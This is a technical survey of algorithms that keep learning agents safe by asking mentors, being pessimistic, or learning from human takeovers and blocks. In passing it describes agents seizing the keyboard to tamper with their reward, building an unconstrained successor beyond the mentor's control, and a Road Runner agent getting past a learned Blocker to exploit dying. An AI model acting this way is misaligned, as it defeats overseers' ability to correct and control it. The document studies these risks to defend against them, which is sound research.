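In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to ordinary rewards in environments with traps. Their proof uses three reductions. In each, they turn a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one and track how much performance is lost. The figures below omit constant factors and are for an example with a million steps, states described by a single number between 0 and 1, L = 1, two actions, and a policy class with Littlestone dimension 5.

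The starting point is a learner that is shown the mentor's action after every step and makes at most five mistakes. In the first reduction, the agent instead queries the mentor at random, on an average of k of the T steps, and learns only from those steps. If the original learner makes at most R mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k) · R mistakes in T steps, because each sampled step represents T/k steps. With R = 5 and k of about 31,600, T/k is about 32, so the agent makes at most about 158 mistakes.

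The second reduction limits the risk from each of these mistakes. Before acting, the agent looks for the nearest state in which it previously asked for help and the mentor took the action the agent now plans to take. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent queries the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it goes ahead. By local generalisation, each mistake then adds at most L times the threshold to the total risk. With a threshold of 0.001, 158 mistakes add at most 0.158.

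This test needs more queries, but not many in one dimension. Covering the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.001 takes about 1,000 answers, and up to twice that because the agent needs nearby answers for each action.

The third reduction brings back reward and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Regret again compares the agent with a mentor on a separate path, and Plaut and colleagues split it into two parts:

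- **State-based regret** is how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, if the mentor were to choose the actions in both.
- **Action-based regret** is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states that the agent actually visits.

If the mentor ends up in a permanently good state and the agent in a permanently bad one, almost all the regret is state-based, because no one could act better than the agent from the state it is in.

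To bound the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues treat leaving the mentor's path as a kind of catastrophe. Local generalisation must now hold for the transition probabilities, which means that using the mentor's answer from a nearby state changes the distribution of the next state only slightly. The total chance of a diversion is then at most 0.158. A diversion loses at most 1 at each remaining step, or a million in all, so the expected loss is at most 158,000. The action-based part adds at most 1 for each of the 158 mistakes.

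This argument requires the agent to avoid every kind of catastrophe that fits the assumptions, because "catastrophe" now means reaching any state that turns out to be worse. The agent meets this condition because it never sees survival probabilities or rewards, so its behaviour can't depend on them and a single run has to satisfy the bound for all of them at once.

The same example looks much better over a longer run:

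| | A million steps | A trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 31,600 (3.2% of steps) | 1 billion (0.1% of steps) |
| Mistakes, at most | 158 | 5,000 |
| Threshold distance | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Total added risk, at most | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Lost reward, at most | 16% of the maximum | 0.5% of the maximum |

The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run, but each one does so much less harm that the total risk falls.

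Local generalisation also rules out some versions of Heaven or Hell. If a2 leads to hell from some state and the mentor's action leads to heaven, the two actions give completely different results, so the mentor can take a2 only in states at least 1/L away (0.1 when L = 10). An agent with a threshold smaller than this distance will always ask before taking a2 in that state. It can still make mistakes, but only ones that shift the odds slightly.

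### The cost of many dimensions

If each state is a list of n numbers, the bounds on regret and on queries both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and, for regret, a logarithmic factor. The exponent is below 1 for every n, so both are sublinear, even though there may be infinitely many states. But it gets close to 1 quickly:

| Numbers describing a state | Exponent | Value at a million steps | Steps until it is 1% of the total |
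|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 9/10 | 251,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With four numbers, the agent may query the mentor on a quarter of a million steps. In the worked example, the bound on lost reward would be five times this, or about 1.26 million. The agent can't lose more than a million anyway, so the bound is uninformative.

The exponent reflects the number of answers needed to cover the space. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about ten points on a line of length 1, 10,000 in four dimensions, and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred dimensions. Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for environments in which the agent can recover from any mistake, so irreversibility does not cause it.

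These are upper bounds, and a real agent may need far fewer queries if its states stay in a small part of the space. Still, they give no useful guarantee for a robot that treats each pixel of a camera image as a separate number. The designer would need to reduce the image to a few numbers that keep safe and dangerous situations far apart. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it doesn't have to query the mentor across the whole space. They also say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because preparing its list of candidate policies takes too much computation.

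### What the agent observes

All these guarantees refer to rewards or survival probabilities, but that doesn't mean the agent sees them.

| | The agent observes | The agent is not told | The guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The state, its reward, and the advisor's action after a delegation | Which hypothesis is true | Discounted reward compared with the best policy |
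| Catastrophe model | The state, and the mentor's action after a query | Survival probabilities | Chance of survival compared with the mentor |
| Learning with irreversible dynamics | The state, and the mentor's action after a query | Rewards and transition probabilities | Total reward compared with the mentor |

In the catastrophe model, Plaut and colleagues hide the survival probabilities from the agent because nobody observes them in real life. A driver who gets home safely doesn't learn whether the risk of a crash was one in a thousand or one in a million.

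The last two rows mean that a designer doesn't have to write a reward function. The final theorem uses reward only to measure performance, and its bound holds for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. Because the agent never receives a reward, it can't exploit a badly written one.

The disadvantage is that the agent cannot notice when the mentor is wrong. If a mentor always takes a slow route, the agent will learn to take it too, and its regret will be zero. Kosoy's agent could find the faster route if the advisor sometimes takes it, but its designer has to supply the correct reward function.

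### Abstaining when nobody can help

Providing a mentor for every deployed system may be impractical, and help may arrive too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can't ask for help but can decline to act.

At each step the agent observes an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be −1,000 or lower. The policy works well on familiar inputs, which lie near the origin. Its reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. If the agent commits, it sees a noisy version of the reward, but if it abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

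Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. This happens when the reward for committing is 1 minus L times the input's distance from the origin, and extreme inputs are common enough that their average distance is infinite. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every option once.

Caution can also fail if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, L is 1, and every input is at a distance of 1,000. Committing either earns 1 every time or loses 999 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. If it commits once to find out, it may lose 999, but if it never commits, it may miss out on 1,000. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with the added option of choosing neither. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when the distance of the inputs grows with the planned length of the run.

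Between these extremes, the agent can learn by limiting where it experiments. The algorithm of Liaw and Plaut draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps, and divides it into small cells. Outside the region the agent always abstains. Inside, it commits in each cell until the rewards there show with high confidence that committing is harmful, and then abstains in that cell for good. With L = 1, the agent accepts that it may lose at most about 14, apart from noise, in a single trial inside the region in order to learn.

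If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret grows at most in proportion to

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(an input is further than ln T from the origin)

The second term is the reward the agent may miss by always abstaining on distant inputs. For any fixed distribution, the share of such inputs shrinks as T grows, so total regret is sublinear.

The logarithms matter at realistic lengths. For one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the first part of the bound is 10,000 and the logarithmic factor is about 190, so their product is 1.9 million, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstains can't lose more than a million. At a billion steps, the bound falls to about 43% of the most such an agent could lose. As with a mentor, the exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

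The agent also needs to know L and the amount of noise in advance, whereas the mentored agent does not need to know L. The agent's choices don't affect which inputs come next, so the model has no traps, and a long enough run can make up for a large loss.

Abstaining also has to be safe. A program that reads X-rays can leave a difficult image for someone else, but a car at motorway speed has no action that is guaranteed to be safe, because even stopping can cause a crash.

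## Mentors for Bayesian agents in general environments

The mentored agents discussed so far have an easier job than most real agents. Kosoy's agent sees the whole state, and the agent of Plaut and colleagues can measure how far its state is from one in which it asked for help. A delivery robot can't see round the next corner and may never be in exactly the same situation twice. The right action may also depend on something that happened weeks ago.

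Marcus Hutter and several co-authors therefore treat the whole history of actions, observations and rewards as the state. A history never repeats, so the agent can't learn by counting what happened the last time it was in the same state. Instead, it treats every program that could produce its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the world. Shorter programs start with more weight, as with the ideal Bayesian imitator described earlier. After each step, the agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to what just happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

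Hutter's AIXI, the best-known agent of this kind, takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under these weights. It is a mathematical ideal because no computer can calculate the weights exactly. Theorists study it to learn which problems would remain even with unlimited computing power.

### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from its current situation. This standard is lenient because even an agent stuck in a trap meets it.

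Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard is dangerous. Suppose an agent has pulled a lever 100 times with bad results. Some program matches the real world until the 101st pull, then gives the maximum reward forever. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it can't tell which of the two worlds it is in, and in the second it misses the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in every computable environment, it has to pull again. The same argument applies to the 102nd pull, and to any sequence of actions that a program can specify, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps coming back, so the agent must try all of them infinitely often.

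Some of those sequences may destroy the agent. If each attempt carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%, and it falls towards zero with more attempts. The agent avoids eventual destruction only if destruction becomes impossible. An advanced agent that can no longer reach any dangerous state has lost most of its abilities and is, in the paper's terms, "incapacitated".

The theorem assumes that no course of action brings rewards close to the maximum forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. However, the three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal try everything even without this assumption.

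AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In the paper's example, one action always earns 0.5. The other either earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or earns 0 forever. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected reward per step from 0.5 to 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the probability it assigns to the action earning 0 forever rises to 99%, and another try is worth at most 0.46 per step. The agent then does better to stop trying the second action, even though that action may earn 1 later.

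### Mentee

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps beliefs about both the world and the mentor's policy. When it chooses its own actions, it maximises expected reward under those beliefs.

The hard part is deciding when to query. For each number of steps m, Mentee estimates how many bits it would learn by letting the mentor act for m steps, multiplies this by a constant η, divides by m, and caps the result at 1. The query probability is a weighted average of these values, with weights of 1/2 for one step, 1/6 for two, 1/12 for three, and so on. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects to learn 5 bits from one step with the mentor, the one-step value adds 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the query probability. Mentee also counts its estimates from recent steps, so that it has a good chance of finishing a longer period with the mentor once it has started.

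Mentee's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn, so the probability that it queries the mentor goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee's expected future reward is at least what the mentor would earn from the same position, and may be higher. This requires the true environment and the mentor's policy to be among Mentee's hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and traps that imposed a penalty of 30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It queried the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test was easy in one respect, because Mentee knew from the start that each cell was empty or held a wall,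 a dispenser or a trap, which an agent with a prior over all programs would not know.

The guarantee of safety covers only exploration. Mentee can still destroy itself with an action that it wrongly believes to be good.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this second danger. Their agent ranks its world models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the plan whose worst result among these models is best. Suppose it has three models and two plans:

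| World model | Belief | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 8% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third | 2% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent prefers plan A, which has an average value of 0.83, compared with 0.59 for plan B. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models and chooses plan B, because plan B's worst value under those models is 0.5 and plan A's is 0. With β = 0.8, it keeps only the first model and chooses plan A.

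A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so this one also has a mentor. At each step it samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It queries the mentor if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive number. In the example, suppose the sampled mentor would earn 0.8, which is 0.3 above plan B's worst value. If the random number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent queries with probability 15%. It also queries whenever its best worst-case value is zero.

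As with Mentee, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and the query probability goes to zero. The main new result is about unprecedented events. For any event E in a suitable class, the probability that the agent is ever the first to make E happen is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world, and c · w is the prior weight of a copy of it in which all rewards are zero after E happens. The two worlds predict the same data until E happens, so evidence from before E cannot distinguish them. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or queries the mentor.

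The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it. The class contains every event that a program can recognise within limits on time and memory, and the designer only has to set those limits high enough to include E. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Letting the mentor act for a long time at the start can help by raising the weight of the true world.

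In a forum post of the same title, Michael Cohen (2020) doubts that the agent would be useful if it were pessimistic enough to make people confident in its safety. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly suggests that a method with no information about human values may not be able to rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

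The paper replies informally that people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them. It also proves that the agent can beat a mentor in a very simple case, where heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor tosses a fair coin. The agent will choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. This doesn't settle Shah's objection, which is about tasks where doing much better than people requires doing something new.

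### Pessimism about the mentor's actions

The pessimistic imitator described earlier, which queries when its plausible models of a person disagree, applies the same idea without a reward to maximise. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this method, in which a model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all others at least as likely.

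The true model always stays in this set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now the true model's prior weight. With |A| possible actions, the cubes of the query probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

In the paper's toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. A recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client leaves once there is strong evidence that someone is misjudging their tastes. The imitator chose among about half a million models of the human agent, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. It averaged 487 queries in 32,768 steps, or about one for every 25 recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

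The theorem explains little of this success, because its bound on the total is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ when every model starts with the same weight. The example also includes the true model among the candidates, which no one can guarantee for a real person.

As long as the true model stays in the plausible set, another theorem bounds the probability that the imitator causes an event that would be unlikely if the person were acting. The bound is weak because it shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability when the person acts.

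### Golden Handcuffs

A more recent agent design is named after golden handcuffs, pay so generous that an employee is afraid to leave. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds that give a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent never receives this penalty, but it can't rule out that something it has never tried would lead to it. The better its current rewards, the less it gains by taking that risk.

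Suppose L is 999, and the agent's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that earning 1 forever is worth 1. The agent can earn 0.6 forever by carrying on as it is, or try a scheme that earns 1 forever if it works. If the scheme has a probability p of leading to −999 forever instead, it is worth 1 − 1,000p. The agent will therefore refuse it if p is above 0.04%.

At each step, one of three things happens:

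1. With a small probability, a rollout begins. The agent picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for a fixed number of steps.
2. If no rollout is under way but even the agent's best plan has a value of −1 or less, a mentor acts. With L = 999, this happens whenever the agent can't avoid at least a 0.2% chance of the permanent penalty.
3. Otherwise the agent follows its best plan.

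The agent learns from the rollouts what each mentor can achieve. The threshold of −1 is a safety trigger, which usually fires because something new has just happened that might lead to the penalty whatever the agent does next. The trigger fires on a limited number of steps, however long the agent runs. The expected number is at most about 7 million if the true world's description takes 100 bits, L is 999 and the discount factor is 0.99.

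The agent's regret at each step is how much more reward the best mentor would get than the agent, starting from the agent's current position. The expected sum of squared regrets over T steps grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) · ln T, so the expected total regret grows no faster than T^(5/6) · √(ln T) and the average regret per step goes to zero. The guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent apply only in the limit and give no rate.

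This regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation, so it ignores the loss from any trap the agent has already fallen into. Protection against traps has to come from a separate theorem about new events, whose guarantee depends on how easy it is to recognise the moment each event happens.

### Stopping complexity

The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end, without trying to read further. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (2017) proves that a close variant is equivalent, up to a constant, to the complexity of listing a set that contains the history and in which no history is the beginning of another. The histories that end when a given event first happens form such a set, because an event can happen for the first time only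 once.

For example, suppose a robot first opens a certain valve at step 731,904. The program "halt when the valve opens" might take 12 bits, so the history up to that step has a stopping complexity of at most 12 bits, even if the rest of the history is hundreds of thousands of bits of noise. Nothing marks the step before, so a program that halts there may have to count to 731,903, which takes about 20 bits for the number alone.

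A low stopping complexity makes the imagined penalty plausible. Take any program that predicts the history correctly, and add a short program that watches for the valve to open and then pays −L forever. The combination fits all the data so far. Each extra bit roughly halves its weight, but a large L makes up for the lost weight. If a program of K bits can recognise an event, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does, as long as

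L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. If L is much larger than this, the agent may still refuse to cause the event after mentors have caused it dozens of times.

With K = 12 and C = 0, an L of 4,096 is enough for the valve. But each extra bit doubles the required L, and recognising harm to a person from camera images would take far more than 12 bits. If K + C is 1,000, L has to be about 10³⁰¹.

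A large L also weakens the guarantee on regret. The bound on the sum of squared regrets includes the term 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). Each squared regret is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative while this term exceeds T. That lasts for about 2 × 10²⁰ steps when L is 999 and about 2 × 10³⁸ steps when L is a million. The agent may do much better than the bound, but the theorems don't show that any single L gives both useful safety and useful performance within a realistic lifetime.

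### How often the mentor acts

In the schedule used for the proof, a rollout starts with probability t^(−1/3) at each free step t, and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. A free step is one that isn't already part of a rollout. With a discount factor of 0.99, and leaving out the safety trigger, this gives:

| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Mentors' share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
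| A thousand | 10% | 115 | 92% |
| A million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| A billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| A trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

At step one million, the agent acts for about 100 steps on average before the next rollout, which lasts 230 steps, so mentors act on 230 out of every 330 steps. At one decision a second, the agent reaches step one million after 12 days and step one trillion after almost 32,000 years.

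Rollouts are long because they have to cover most of the agent's discounted future. At step one million, a rollout covers about 90% of the discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rollout needs only 23 steps and the mentors' share at step one million is about 19%, but the agent gives little weight to anything more than a few dozen steps ahead.

### Where the guarantees run out

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent. The pessimistic agent's theorem allows a version that protects only against events a program can recognise quickly, but that version is still very slow. Cohen's post suggests replacing the worst-case calculation with an adversary that looks for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. The Golden Handcuffs paper cites evidence that neural networks work well because they approximate ideal Bayesian prediction, and earlier work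 that trained pessimism into reward models for language models. This makes an approximation plausible, but the theorems wouldn't automatically apply to it, and the paper says it would need testing.

Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs still maximise a reward, so they may try to tamper with it. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose reward is a number that someone types on a keyboard. One of the agent's hypotheses may be that the reward measures how satisfied the operators are, and another that it is whatever number the keyboard sends. An ordinary Bayesian agent may find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both hypotheses seriously won't, because seizing the keyboard would leave the operators dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and don't claim that it is conclusive. Golden Handcuffs prevents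 tampering only if a short enough program can detect it.

The agent can repeat a mentor's mistakes. The theorems about new events allow a mentor to cause any such event, and once this has happened often enough, the agent may cause it too. Even a careful mentor may go wrong when taking over from another policy, because that policy can leave it in a situation it would never have got into itself. Golden Handcuffs acknowledges the need to study how realistic it is to expect mentors never to cause a catastrophe.

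The agent is also wary of new events that would be beneficial. If curing a disease takes a step that no mentor would take, and a short program can recognise that step, the agent won't take it either. The designers suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors and proving mathematically that they are safe.

Finally, the agent might build a successor that lacks its constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The theorem rules this out only if a short program can recognise that the agent has built a successor, which would be difficult if the agent assembled it through many ordinary-looking steps. The designers list this as an unsolved problem.

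## Training from human takeovers and corrections

Engineers who train real robots have to work with neural networks and with people who react slowly, lose concentration and change their minds. Their methods have weaker guarantees than the Bayesian agents of the previous section, but several have trained a robot or a simulated car in about an hour or less.

### Four ways to involve a person

| Protocol | Data it produces | What it demands of the person |
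|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for help | The person's actions in states where the agent expected trouble | Interruptions, with free time between them |
| The person takes over | The agent's rejected action, the person's action, and the steps the person let pass | Constant watching, and guessing what the agent will do next |
| The person blocks an action | A "safe" or "dangerous" label for every proposed action | Constant watching, in an environment slow enough to react to |
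| The person scores or corrects | A score for what the agent did, or the action it should have taken | Constant watching for live scores, though corrections can wait until after the run |

Steps where a person does not intervene are useful because they suggest that the agent's behaviour was acceptable, but only if the person was paying attention. Some systems mix protocols, such as *BlenDAgger* (2026), which blends the person's commands with the robot's instead of handing over control completely.

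Letting the agent ask for help tires the person least, but there may be nobody watching when the agent fails to recognise a danger.

### Why copied behaviour drifts

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use a mentor, trains a network to copy recorded demonstrations. The demonstrations include only states that the mentor reached, so a mistake may take the network into a state that isn't in the recordings, where it is likely to make another mistake.

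Suppose a robot has to follow a path for 100 steps and copies the mentor correctly 99.9% of the time while it is on the path. It will make a mistake in about one run in ten. If it can't find its way back, it loses an average of 50 steps after a mistake, so the expected loss is about 5 steps per run. On a path of 200 steps, a mistake is about twice as likely and loses twice as many steps, so the expected loss is about four times as large.

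Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. If the copy has an error rate of ε in the mentor's states, it can lose up to T²ε over T steps, where each step costs at most 1. Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the mentor doing the task and train a policy to copy the recordings.
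2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the mentor for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

The policy now learns what to do after its own mistakes. If its error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself, its expected loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the mentor takes over afterwards. If the mentor could get back to the path within three steps, the robot with a 0.1% error rate would lose at most 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 steps per run on average, or 0.6 on the longer path. If a mistake can lead into a trap, u may be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

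Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Extra demonstration laps didn't improve behavioural cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger's player also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert's labels showed it how to escape.

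### Scores from a human trainer

Scoring an agent's behaviour is easier than demonstrating the task, and the trainer doesn't need to be good at the task. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, the best-known early method for learning from such scores, in 2009. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes it, the trainer watches the agent and gives −1, 0 or +1. The program learns to predict the score for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score.

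*Deep TAMER* (2017) used a deep neural network for the predictions so the agent could learn from screen images. Nine people each trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. After 15 minutes, the agents outperformed the best deep reinforcement learning methods of the time and the original TAMER, and most also outperformed their trainers.

TAMER treats a score as a fixed judgement of an action, but people change their standards as a learner improves. A trainer may praise a robot for moving slowly towards a goal on the first day and scold it for the same speed a week later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) therefore treats the score as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour. If an action is worth 5, its advantage is +2 when the agent normally achieves 3 and −2 when it normally achieves 7.

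The paper's algorithm, COACH, uses the score f directly to adjust the policy's parameters θ:

change in θ = step size × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

In COACH, a positive score from the human trainer makes the agent's action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a trainer used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot to navigate and follow things.

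Scores also arrive late, so COACH assigns each one to an earlier action. Its designers used a delay of 0.2 seconds. A later version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), worked with a delay of about a second. The right delay depends on the task and the trainer, and if it is set incorrectly, the score goes to the wrong action.

### Blocking catastrophes

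A score comes after the action, so it can't prevent harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could stop an agent from ever causing a catastrophe during training. Their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning, has three stages:

1. For about four hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game, replaces any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
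2. The program trains a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions.
3. The Blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The agent still learns the game from its ordinary score. Two of the researchers oversaw play in three Atari games, and in each they defined one event as catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
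| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defences | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that were penalised but not blocked caused fewer, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because once an agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it had no recent examples of the penalty and gradually forgot to avoid it as training continued. Because of this forgetting, the Blocker has to stay in place permanently.

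A learned Blocker failed in Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1 than by going on to Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples.

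The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Even so, at 0.0001 deaths per frame, an agent would die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human time needed:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The Blocker needs examples of what to block, but an agent that has already learned to avoid catastrophes attempts one only about every 100,000 observations. Starting with such an agent would raise the total to about 110 days.

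### Learning from takeovers without a reward

When a person takes over, they provide information about both what the agent should have done and what it should not have done. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to take over, uses only the person's actions. Proxy value propagation (PVP), first presented in 2023, uses both kinds of information. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains a value function Q(s, a) without any reward.

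Suppose the agent is about to accelerate towards a parked car, and the person takes over and brakes. The program trains Q to give +1 for braking in that state and −1 for accelerating. For every recorded step, including those the person let pass, it also trains Q to satisfy

Q(s, a) = γ · (the highest Q available in the next state)

This spreads the labels to states where nobody intervened. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so half the examples in each training batch come from takeovers to keep the agent from forgetting them.

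Five students with driving licences took part in the study. In the MetaDrive simulator, the agent had to drive to a destination through traffic and obstacles. The table gives results with keyboard controls, tested in unfamiliar scenes with nobody supervising:

| Method | Total training steps | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 86% |
| IWR, which imitates takeovers | 45,000 | 35,800 | 47% |
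| HACO, an earlier shared-control method | 40,000 | 19,200 | 14% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 5% |
| Behavioural cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 7% |
| Soft actor-critic, with a hand-written reward | 1,000,000 | None | 82% |

Training with PVP took a little over an hour. Adding the simulator's reward didn't help, and that run had a 76% success rate. In Grand Theft Auto V, an agent learned to drive a set of routes in 16 minutes. These figures are somewhat flattering because the researchers reported the best saved version from each run and ran most of the human-supervised baselines fewer times than PVP.

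Participants also found PVP less stressful than HG-DAgger, rating them 4.7 and 3.2 out of 5, where 5 is the most relaxed. One reason is that the PVP agent doesn't act randomly. When the researchers added randomness in another driving simulator, success fell from 73% to 20%, and participants complained that the car's swerving made it hard to respond.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, took the method to real robots. Their version, PVP4Real, adds a term that keeps the policy close to the person's actions. A person supervised each robot for about seven minutes, and training finished within 15. They compared it with behavioural cloning on the same amount of human data, about 2,000 steps, with 20 trials per test:

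| Test | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot drives down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Delivery robot avoids fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Delivery robot avoids a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Delivery robot stops for someone who steps out | 60% | 100% |
| Four-legged robot follows a person round a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

Nobody demonstrated the sharp turn during training. The results show that a short period of supervision can teach a useful skill, but they don't show that the robots are safe. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The delivery robot also failed two of its 20 trials with a walking person.

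### Learning when to ask

PVP requires someone to watch the agent throughout. The usual alternative is to train several copies of the policy and have the agent ask for help when the copies disagree by more than a fixed amount. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives a driving example of how this can go wrong, in which disagreement stayed low when the car in front turned suddenly and rose on a bend that the agent could already handle.

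The AIM method learns to predict when the mentor would intervene. It trains a value function to give −1 to the mentor's actions and +1 to the agent's actions when they differ substantially from the mentor's. The agent asks the mentor for help when the value of its planned action is among the highest 5% in its recent experience, and takes back control when its own choice is close to the mentor's. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions get high values.

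The mentor in these experiments was a trained neural network, with no human participants. After 2,000 steps of the mentor's time in MetaDrive, AIM's agent succeeded in 82% of tests, compared with 58% to 62% for the other interactive methods and 84% for the mentor itself. For HG-DAgger and PVP, those 2,000 steps include every step that the mentor watched, but AIM's agent also drove more than 5,000 unsupervised steps that are not counted. AIM therefore needs less of the mentor's time in a simulator, but on a public road someone would have to watch those extra steps too.

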